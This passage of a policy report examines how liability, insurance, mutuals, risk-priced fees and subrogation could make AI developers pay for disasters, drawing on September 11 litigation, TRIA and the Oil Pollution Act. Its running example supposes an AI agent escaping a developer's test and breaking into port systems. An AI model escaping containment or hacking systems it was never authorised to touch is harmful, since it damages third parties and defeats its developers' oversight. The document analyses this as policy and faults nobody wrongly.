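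Political pressure could distort the fee even if the survey were perfect, because officials choose which disasters to include and estimate the harm. Leaving one disaster off the list would remove its part of the fee. In 2012 Congress voted to bring federal flood insurance premiums closer to the real risk, but homeowners protested, and two years later Congress reversed much of the increase. There are fewer AI developers than homeowners, but they have far more money for lobbying, and they could argue that the fee helps foreign competitors.

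Some of the revenue would go to safety research through quadratic financing, a way of matching private contributions that favours projects with many supporters. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, it receives $25 million, of which the government adds $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. A developer could cheat by splitting its $5 million among five subsidiaries, so the agency would have to check who was behind each contribution.

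Money spent on research isn't available to victims. A $50 million fee on each of ten training runs a year would raise $500 million, and taxpayers would still have to cover almost all of the $100 billion after a disaster. The fee mainly gives developers a reason to be careful.

### A mutual owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Lawfare, September 2026), Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose that developers insure each other through a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool research. They argue that ordinary liability won't do this, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

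Suppose five developers each put $400 million into a mutual, and one of them causes a $2 billion accident. That developer loses its $400 million, and the other four lose $1.6 billion between them, so each member has a reason to ask how its rivals contain their agents. But the developer that caused the accident loses only a fifth of what it would have lost alone. The mutual makes its members safer only if their supervision of each other reduces risk more than sharing losses increases it, so it would need inspections, separate premiums and a retention for each member.

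Mutual insurers have often disciplined the members whose risks they cover. Trout notes that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes one that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Shipowners' mutuals insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims by others. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points to large American law firms, which insure each other even though they compete fiercely for clients. It argues that making AI developers share each other's unpaid damages would push them to insure each other too.

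Engineers from the developers could work temporarily at the mutual, as nuclear engineers have done at their industry's safety body. They would bring knowledge that an ordinary insurer lacks, but they would also inspect rival companies' secrets and later return to their old jobs.

Supervision among only five members could easily become too friendly or too hostile. A developer that expects another member to inspect it soon has a reason to be lenient when inspecting that member. Alternatively, the four largest could write standards that a smaller competitor couldn't afford to meet. A government representative on the board might help with both problems, and competition authorities would have to decide which kinds of cooperation to allow.

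Membership in a mutual would probably need to be compulsory, because the safest developer gains least from sharing losses and might leave, and the richest could insure itself. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes an existing voluntary arrangement, a document released in October by the White House and some leading AI companies that sets out a path towards self-regulation. A company that ignores such a commitment risks embarrassment, whereas a mutual could raise the company's premium or end its cover.

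Kvist, Dattani and Trout, who argue for the idea in Lawfare, have a commercial interest in it. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, where Trout works. The company has its own safety standard, AIUC-1 (Fortune 2025), and a mutual that enforced standards would be a natural customer for a company that writes them. This is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell AI insurance, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

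Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* objects that test results are no longer independent when the same company tests a model and insures it. This objection is in tension with the argument that a financial stake keeps testers honest, but both can be right. An insurer that expects to pay claims has good reason to find out the truth for itself, but a reinsurer or a regulator shouldn't rely on the test results it publishes. The article also quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found in June 2026 that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

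### Why insurers may not reduce harm

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, doubt that insurers make good regulators. An insurer makes money by predicting losses, which it can do without preventing them, and a safer customer can be less profitable. If an insurer adds 30% to expected claims, it earns $3 million on a customer expected to cause $10 million of losses and $1.5 million on one expected to cause $5 million.

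Competition also discourages insurers from investing in prevention. If one insurer spends $10 million teaching a developer to contain its agents, another can offer the safer developer a cheaper policy the next year. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that retentions and deductibles shouldn't count as a benefit of insurance, since they are the part of the loss that isn't insured.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) draw on experience with cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. Cyber premiums depend heavily on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. If AI insurers do the same, a careful developer and a careless one of equal size will pay roughly the same premium.

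Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. That shows they charged enough in total, helped by policies that excluded many catastrophes, but not that they made anyone more secure. Trout accepts that the figures are little evidence of how well insurers priced individual customers. A crude premium based on size could still discourage developers from training too many models, even if it didn't make each one safer.

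A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm. It saves as much when victims' chance of proving their case falls by a fifth as when accidents fall by a fifth. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers brought in after a company suffered a cyberattack, often through its insurer, sometimes told investigators not to write down how the company could improve its defences, because a court might later see the advice, and that the company learned less from the attack as a result.

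Strict liability would remove part of the reason for this, because a report that admits carelessness would cost the developer less. It would also change the incentives of a mutual or any other insurer with a monopoly. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers every developer could keep claims down by keeping standards low. Under strict liability, low standards would lead to more claims. Lawyers could still dispute whether the developer's agent caused the damage, so the law or the insurance policy would have to require developers to keep their logs and hand them over.

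Trout agrees with the sceptics that most insurance mandates would achieve little. If a law required thousands of AI companies to carry about $100 million each against every kind of harm, insurers would compete on price, wait to learn the risk from claims, and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. Trout's narrower mandate would require frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating, and the insurer couldn't exclude the named catastrophes.

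An insurer that owes $2 billion on each of five policies has a strong reason to reduce the risk before a loss occurs. Abraham and Schwarcz themselves accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. But commercial insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500 million, so the plan depends on a mutual or a compulsory pool. Either would replace competition among insurers with a single private regulator, and developers would have no alternative if its rules were bad.

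A high retention relies less on inspections. A developer that has to pay the first $10 billion of losses itself has a reason to be careful even if its insurer never inspects it. Abraham and Schwarcz's point still holds, since the developer is careful because it is uninsured for that amount. The retention also works only while the developer has $10 billion, so the government would need to check its finances regularly.

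Some critics also worry that private supervision would leave governments without experts of their own. Trout takes this concern seriously but notes that insurers have sometimes helped regulators. For example, American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

### Expected bailouts

All of these arrangements work less well if developers expect the government to rescue them. Governments find it hard to let an essential industry fail or leave disaster victims without help, and companies know this. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard".

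Rescuing a developer weakens its incentive to spend on safety more than compensating its victims does. In the earlier care model, a developer with $20 billion in assets and no insurance spends $69 million a year on safety, even when the government pays victims for the harm beyond those assets. If its owners expect a 50% chance that the government will save their $20 billion, the developer spends only $35 million.

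The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the largest in American history, suggests that the government won't necessarily rescue a company that causes a disaster. BP paid more than $60 billion in costs and damages after the rig exploded in 2010. The government's emergency services helped contain the spill, but Trout, who looked at the case only briefly, found little sign of charity towards the companies responsible. Politicians may be harder on a company that has just caused a disaster than its owners expect. But they may be gentler with an AI developer than with BP. The country had other oil companies, whereas it might be unwilling to lose its best AI laboratory.

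Owners also have future profits to protect. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose research Trout discusses, show that a company can take more care than its assets alone would suggest if an accident would end a profitable business. If an accident would cost the owners of the $20 billion developer another $30 billion in future profits, they spend $115 million on safety. But Evans and Gilpatric also find that a company takes less care than its assets alone would suggest when it is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident. This may be true of a developer that thinks it must release its next model before its rivals or go bankrupt.

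An explicit backstop could make rescues less likely or more likely. Trout argues that TRIA and Price-Anderson reduced the problem, because companies accepted more private insurance in return for a clear federal promise. That seems plausible where the law sets in advance what the company must pay first. Legislators could go further by having the backstop pay only victims, and only after the developer's shareholders have lost their investment.

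### Harm that leaves nobody to collect

Liability can discipline a developer only if victims are able to sue and collect after the disaster. If an AI model killed everyone, or destroyed the courts and the banking system, its developer would pay nothing. A private insurer would have no reason to charge for that risk, because it would never have to pay a claim. The same is true of a mutual, whose members would have no pool left to protect. Even a perfectly informed insurer would therefore charge a developer too little for its most dangerous work.

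The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI agent escapes and does $50 million of damage, and one in 100 such escapes would cause $1 trillion of harm, more than anyone could pay. A court could add $10 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of the larger disaster. The developer would then pay for the full risk it created through smaller accidents, where victims can still sue.

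Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional, that juries would be guessing at the odds, and that developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their models safer. Some of the worst disasters may also happen without smaller accidents first.

The fee Trout proposes avoids the courts because the developer pays it before the training run begins. To cover extinction, though, the agency would have to put a price on the harm. If it valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean a fee of $80 billion for a single run. No developer would pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban on any run that experts thought even slightly likely to kill everyone. A government that wanted this result could forbid such runs directly, and would then need inspectors who could recognise one before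 it started.

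## Paying victims first and recovering from the developer

A government can combine the speed of first-party cover with the pressure that liability puts on the developer. The victim's insurer or a public fund pays first, then tries to recover the money from the developer through subrogation. Paying victims first usually works, but recovery has a poor record, and the developer's incentive to be careful depends on it.

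### How the claim changes hands

In the port example, the insurer paid $950 million of the $1 billion loss, and the government refunded the insurer $700 million of that. The insurer can now sue the developer for the full $950 million, and the port keeps its claim for the $50 million it bore itself. The port can repair its systems while the insurer's lawyers demand the developer's logs, hire investigators and negotiate.

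An insurer that pays a victim, such as a port, gets only the rights that the victim had against the developer. Companies that work together often agree in advance that neither company's insurer will sue the other company, as landlords and tenants do over fires. The liability limit in a developer's standard terms also binds a customer's insurer.

The insurer also has to prove the port's case against the developer, and the evidence may not exist. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Joani Green of the security company S-RM, who warns that ordinary logs may not be enough to reconstruct what an AI agent did. Investigators also need the prompts, the model's responses and a record of the tools it used, and the developer holds most of these.

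Even an insurer that wins its suit can collect only what the developer has. Many American states apply a "made whole" rule, under which an insurer generally can't share in the recovery until its policyholder has recovered its full loss. Under that rule, the port would get its $50 million before the insurer got anything.

An insurer may also have less incentive to sue if it insures both the port and the developer, because it would be paying part of the recovery itself.

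### Compensation after September 11

The largest test of this approach followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath* (Barry and Kwarta, 2019) describes more than 15 years of lawsuits. Barry was American Airlines' lead lawyer, so the account comes from the defence, but the main sums are in court records.

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress capped each airline's liability at the amount of its insurance coverage. The same law created the Victim Compensation Fund for injured people and the families of the dead. Applicants gave up the right to sue anyone except the terrorists and their supporters. In return, they didn't have to show that anyone had been careless.

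Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, calculated each family's lost income from the victim's age, earnings and dependants. The formula counted earnings only up to $231,000 a year, and the fund subtracted life insurance and similar payments from each award. By June 2004 the fund had made 5,560 awards worth about $7.05 billion, and about 98.5% of eligible claimants had used it.

Taxpayers provided all of that money. The law gave the United States a right of subrogation, but Barry and Kwarta mention no suit by the government against the airlines. The fund paid nothing for buildings or lost business income.

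Property insurers paid for much of that damage and then sued the airlines, their security companies and others. Plaintiffs eventually named more than 30 defendants, because each one's liability was capped at its insurance limit and adding defendants increased the insurance available.

The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground and that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In 2003 the judge, Alvin Hellerstein, rejected both arguments at a preliminary stage. He reasoned that a hijacking could foreseeably endanger people below, even if hijackers might never have flown planes into buildings before. A court could apply similar reasoning to an AI developer that argued no AI agent had ever shut down a port.

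Other rulings helped the defendants. For example, Judge Hellerstein held that American Airlines owed nothing for the tower that United's plane had hit. If agents from two developers broke into different parts of a port's network, the port's insurer might likewise have to divide the damage between the two developers.

| Who claimed | Against whom | Sought | Received | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured people and bereaved families | Victim Compensation Fund | Set by a formula | $7.05 billion | By 2004 |
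| World Trade Center leaseholders | Their own property insurers | Up to two payments of $3.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 2007 |
| Property insurers and some uninsured businesses | Airlines and security companies | $4.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 2010 |
| Cantor Fitzgerald, a bond dealer | American Airlines | Nearly $1 billion | $135 million | 2013 |
| World Trade Center leaseholders | Airlines and other aviation companies | $13.7 billion | $95 million | 2017 |

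The property insurers' group recovered 27 cents for each dollar it claimed. According to *World Trade Center Properties LLC v. Certain Underwriters*, an appeals court decision, the settlement used up the insurance of Huntleigh, the company that had screened United's passengers. The courts also held that defendants could pay whoever settled first and didn't have to save money for everyone else. Because a developer's assets are limited, an insurer that settled first could similarly leave less for the truckers.

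First-party insurance didn't pay everyone quickly either. The World Trade Center's leaseholders and their insurers fought for years over whether the two planes were one event or two, because the $3.5 billion limit applied to each event. Insurers and policyholders could have the same dispute over whether an agent that breaks into ten terminals in one night has caused one event or ten.

The leaseholders' insurance then weakened their case against the airlines. Under New York law, courts subtract insurance payments from damages for the same loss. In 2013 Hellerstein put the leaseholders' possible damages for the main complex at $2.8 billion, less than the $4.1 billion they had already received from insurers, and dismissed their claims. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted the subtraction but ordered a new valuation of the leases. The parties settled for $95 million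 before a final ruling.

The three settlements with aviation companies totaled $1.43 billion, less than 6% of the more than $25 billion that plaintiffs had sought for property damage and lost income. No jury decided whether the airlines or the security companies had been careless. "All this will remain a mystery," Hellerstein said, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Final 9/11 airplane lawsuit settles*.

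These results are probably worse than an insurer should expect in an AI case. The plaintiffs had to blame the airlines for failing to stop someone else's crime, while a developer whose own test released the agent is much closer to the cause. But Congress limited the airlines' liability after the attack, which might lead an AI developer to expect the same help.

### What TRIA lets the government recover

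The *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) gives the United States a right of subrogation for anything it pays. It also sends victims' lawsuits over death, injury and property damage to one or more federal courts once the Treasury has certified an attack. Those courts generally apply the law of the state where the attack happened.

This rule does not protect people or organisations that knowingly take part in the attack, conspire in it or aid it, so victims can still sue them under state law. An AI developer that did not know its model had helped terrorists plan a bombing would not be in this group. The port's insurer could still sue the developer in the federal court, but would probably have to show that the developer had been careless about safeguards.

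A separate part of the law helps victims collect from terrorists. The United States freezes the assets of terrorist organisations and of governments it designates as sponsors of terrorism. Someone who wins a judgment against one of them can collect compensatory damages, but not punitive damages, from its frozen assets. The president can exempt certain diplomatic property in the interest of national security. Access to frozen assets helps victims when the defendant's money would otherwise be out of reach, but it doesn't help much against a small group with no money.

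TRIA's formula may also give insurers little reason to sue. In the earlier bombing example, the port's insurer paid $950 million and the Treasury refunded $440 million. Suppose the insurer then spends $30 million on a lawsuit and recovers $100 million from a careless security company. If the Treasury recalculates its share from the lower net loss of $850 million, it owes only

$$0.8\times(850-400)=360$$

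million dollars. The Treasury gains $80 million and the insurer keeps $20 million, less than it spent on lawyers. An AI scheme that relied on insurers to pursue the developer would therefore have to share their legal costs or bring the cases itself.

Insurers with most of their losses covered may also settle claims against their policyholders too generously. The Treasury's rules for the programme, *31 CFR Part 50*, provide for advance approval of settlements.

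### When the only loss is money

Courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss, meaning lost income without injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In 1980, two ships collided in a channel near New Orleans and spilled a toxic chemical, leading authorities to close the waterway for weeks. Shipping companies, marinas, bait shops and seafood restaurants sued for lost business. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1985, but its ruling did not affect the commercial fishermen's claims.

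The usual argument for this rule is that losses from one accident can spread through an economy without any natural stopping point. If the restaurant can sue, perhaps its laundry can too. The rule keeps lawsuits manageable, but it spares the person who caused the accident from paying for a large part of the harm.

At the port, an exporter could claim for fruit that rotted, because the fruit was its property. A trucking firm that only lost three weeks of work probably couldn't claim. It is less certain whether the port itself could. A crane motor burned out by the agent would count as physical damage, but courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data does.

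The trucking firm could buy insurance against stoppages at businesses it depends on. These policies often have a waiting period, a list of covered suppliers and a low limit. Suppose the firm loses $20,000 a day for 21 days, and its policy has a three-day wait and a $250,000 limit. It would receive $250,000 of its $420,000 loss, whereas a lawsuit would probably have brought it nothing.

The rule also makes subrogation worthless for that loss. The trucking firm had no right to sue the developer, so its insurer has none to take over. A backstop could pay every trucker in full and still leave the developer with no reason to prevent their losses, unless legislators also changed the rule.

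First-party cover also leaves out people who never bought it. Uninsured and underinsured businesses sued the aviation companies for about $6 billion after September 11, but they had to wait years and share the defendants' limited insurance. The Victim Compensation Fund paid people whether or not they had insurance, but only for deaths and injuries. A fund for AI accidents could also pay uninsured truckers if Congress included lost income.

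### A fund that bills the spiller

The United States already has a fund that pays for some financial losses and then tries to recover the money from whoever caused them. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the act, a fishing company harmed by a spill first sends its claim to the spiller. If the spiller refuses to pay, or hasn't settled within 90 days, the company can claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund instead of suing. The fund pays valid claims, takes over the company's rights against the spiller and seeks repayment.

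Two features of the law remove obstacles that someone harmed by AI might face. Liability is strict, so claimants don't have to show that the captain was careless. They can also recover profits lost because of damage to property or natural resources they don't own, so a hotel can claim for bookings cancelled because of oil on a public beach.

The fund gets much of its money from a flat tax on oil, which was 9 cents a barrel in 2025, or about 0.13% of a $70 barrel. Refineries and importers pay the tax, and the shipowner may not, so critics are right that the tax itself deters nothing.

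The fund's right to recover its payments gives shipowners a reason to prevent spills, which the tax can't do. Suppose a spill causes $300 million of harm, and the law limits the shipowner's liability to $100 million. The fund pays the claimants and bills the shipowner for $100 million, so the shipowner has as much at stake as if the claimants had sued. The tax covers the other $200 million, and for that part of the harm the critics have a point. But the limit doesn't apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of federal safety rules, so a careless shipowner risks owing the full $300 million.

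Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990. This is encouraging, but the drop is hard to credit to liability because the same law also required new tankers to have double hulls.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 was far too large for the fund, which could then spend at most $1 billion on one spill. Most of the compensation came from BP, which could afford it and gave up its statutory limit on damages. An AI fund couldn't count on a developer to do the same. If a developer owed $10 billion and had only $4 billion, the fund would be $6 billion short. With a 1% yearly chance of such an accident, a tax of $60 million a year would cover the shortfall on average, but saving $6 billion would take a century, so the Treasury would have to lend the money.

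Congress also requires the owners or operators of most large ships to prove they can pay up to their liability limit, usually through an insurer or another guarantor whom claimants can sue directly. Without a similar requirement, an AI developer could respond to the recovery right by keeping its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

### Who answers for a model that acts on its own

Recovery depends on someone being liable, and in 2026 American politicians were arguing about who that should be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies, Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in. His position is hard to reconcile with a cheap backstop for developers, but it fits well with paying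 victims and recovering the money from developers.

Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be, and both the developer and the customer shape what an agent does.

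Another difficulty is that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent breaks into a port's systems without anyone asking it to. Gabriel Weil, who proposed making developers pay for near misses, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That may be too pessimistic for civil cases, since the port's insurer could still sue for negligence, but the case would be expensive and the result uncertain.

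Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced one of several proposals before Congress, a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc describes the test for developers as whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so the port's insurer would still have to argue about what was reasonable.

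Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That standard suits subrogation better, because the insurer would mainly have to prove causation.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a model state law that imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. A second model law from the institute treats frontier models as products and allows joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of several responsible companies. If the developer had only $4 billion, the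 port's insurer could try to collect the rest from a business that had deployed the agent.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would similarly use deployers as a backup source of compensation. A deployer that had misused or modified a model could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

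Trout prefers to make the developer strictly and exclusively liable, because an insurer can then concentrate on one company's precautions. The September 11 cases support the practical case for this, since plaintiffs sued more than 30 defendants and the litigation produced more than 100 depositions but no verdict. Exclusive liability would spare the port's insurer most of that litigation. But the other companies would no longer contribute to compensation, so exclusive liability needs a backstop more than joint liability does.

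Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work and could discourage open-source models. A developer that publishes a model can't see how people use it and doesn't charge them for it, so it has no obvious way to price the risk. Kahn adds that AI companies might start competing with their customers, perhaps because a company that must pay for every misuse would rather control the finished product.

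Others object to relying on lawsuits alone. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the fact is inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects perverse, and calls for independent experts to check developers' precautions beforehand. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. Recovery rights can work alongside regulation, because the logs that inspectors need would also help an insurer prove its case.

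### A $10 billion accident under four designs

Suppose the agent stops ten ports that run the same software, and each loses $1 billion. Each has the same policy as the original port, and the developer can pay $4 billion. The chance of this accident is 1% a year, and the developer could halve it by spending $10 million a year on containment. That would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm, so the developer should spend the money.

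The developer will spend the money only if doing so cuts its own costs by more than $10 million. The table compares four designs, assuming that courts hold the developer liable for everything unless the law bars claims. In the two designs that insure developers, the developer pays the first $500 million, its insurers pay the next $2.5 billion, and the government pays the rest.

| Design | Who is paid | Who finally pays | What the developer still has at stake | Developer's yearly saving from halving the risk |
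|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim cover without recourse | Ports receive $9.5 billion from their insurers | Government $7 billion, insurers $2.5 billion, ports $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0 |
| Victim cover with recourse | Ports receive $9.5 billion, then the other $0.5 billion from the developer | Government $4.4 billion, developer $4 billion, insurers $1.6 billion | All $4 billion of its assets | $20 million |
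| Developer cover with a flat fee | Ports receive $10 billion after proving their claims | Government $7 billion, insurers $2.5 billion, developer $0.5 billion | Its $500 million retention | $2.5 million |
| Developer cover with a risk-priced fee | Ports receive $10 billion after proving their claims | Government $7 billion, insurers $2.5 billion, developer $0.5 billion | Its retention, and a higher fee if it is careless | $50 million |

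In the second design, the ports recover their retentions first, and the insurers and the government split the remaining $3.5 billion in proportion to what they paid. The figures exclude legal costs, damage to the developer's reputation and the fees paid before the accident, which developers would partly pass on to customers.

Only the second and fourth designs lead the developer to spend the $10 million. The risk-priced fee does so only if the insurer and the government can see how careful the developer is. Recourse does so without anyone inspecting the developer beforehand, but someone has to win the case afterwards.

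If the insurers and the government recovered 27 cents on the dollar, as the property insurers' group did in 2010, the developer would pay $2.7 billion. Halving the risk would then save it $13.5 million a year, still enough to justify the containment. But if they recovered less than 6 cents, as the September 11 property claimants did overall, the developer would save less than $3 million a year and would skip the containment. Strict liability and compulsory logs could therefore determine whether recourse changes the developer's behaviour.

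Recourse also stops working if the developer can insure itself against it cheaply. With a flat-priced liability policy covering $3.5 billion of its $4 billion exposure, the developer would again save $2.5 million a year. To prevent this, the premium would have to depend on the developer's care, or the law would have to leave more of the exposure uninsured.

Even perfect recourse leaves $6 billion that the developer can't repay. A precaution that halved the risk for $30 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but it would save the developer only $20 million, so the developer wouldn't take it.

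A government could close the gap by charging the developer a risk-priced fee for that $6 billion alone. At a 1% chance, the fee would be $60 million a year, and halving the risk would cut it by $30 million. Adding the $20 million from recourse would bring the developer's savings to the full $50 million. If officials could not judge the developer's precautions and charged a flat fee instead, the developer would still save the $20 million, which is enough to pay for the first precaution.
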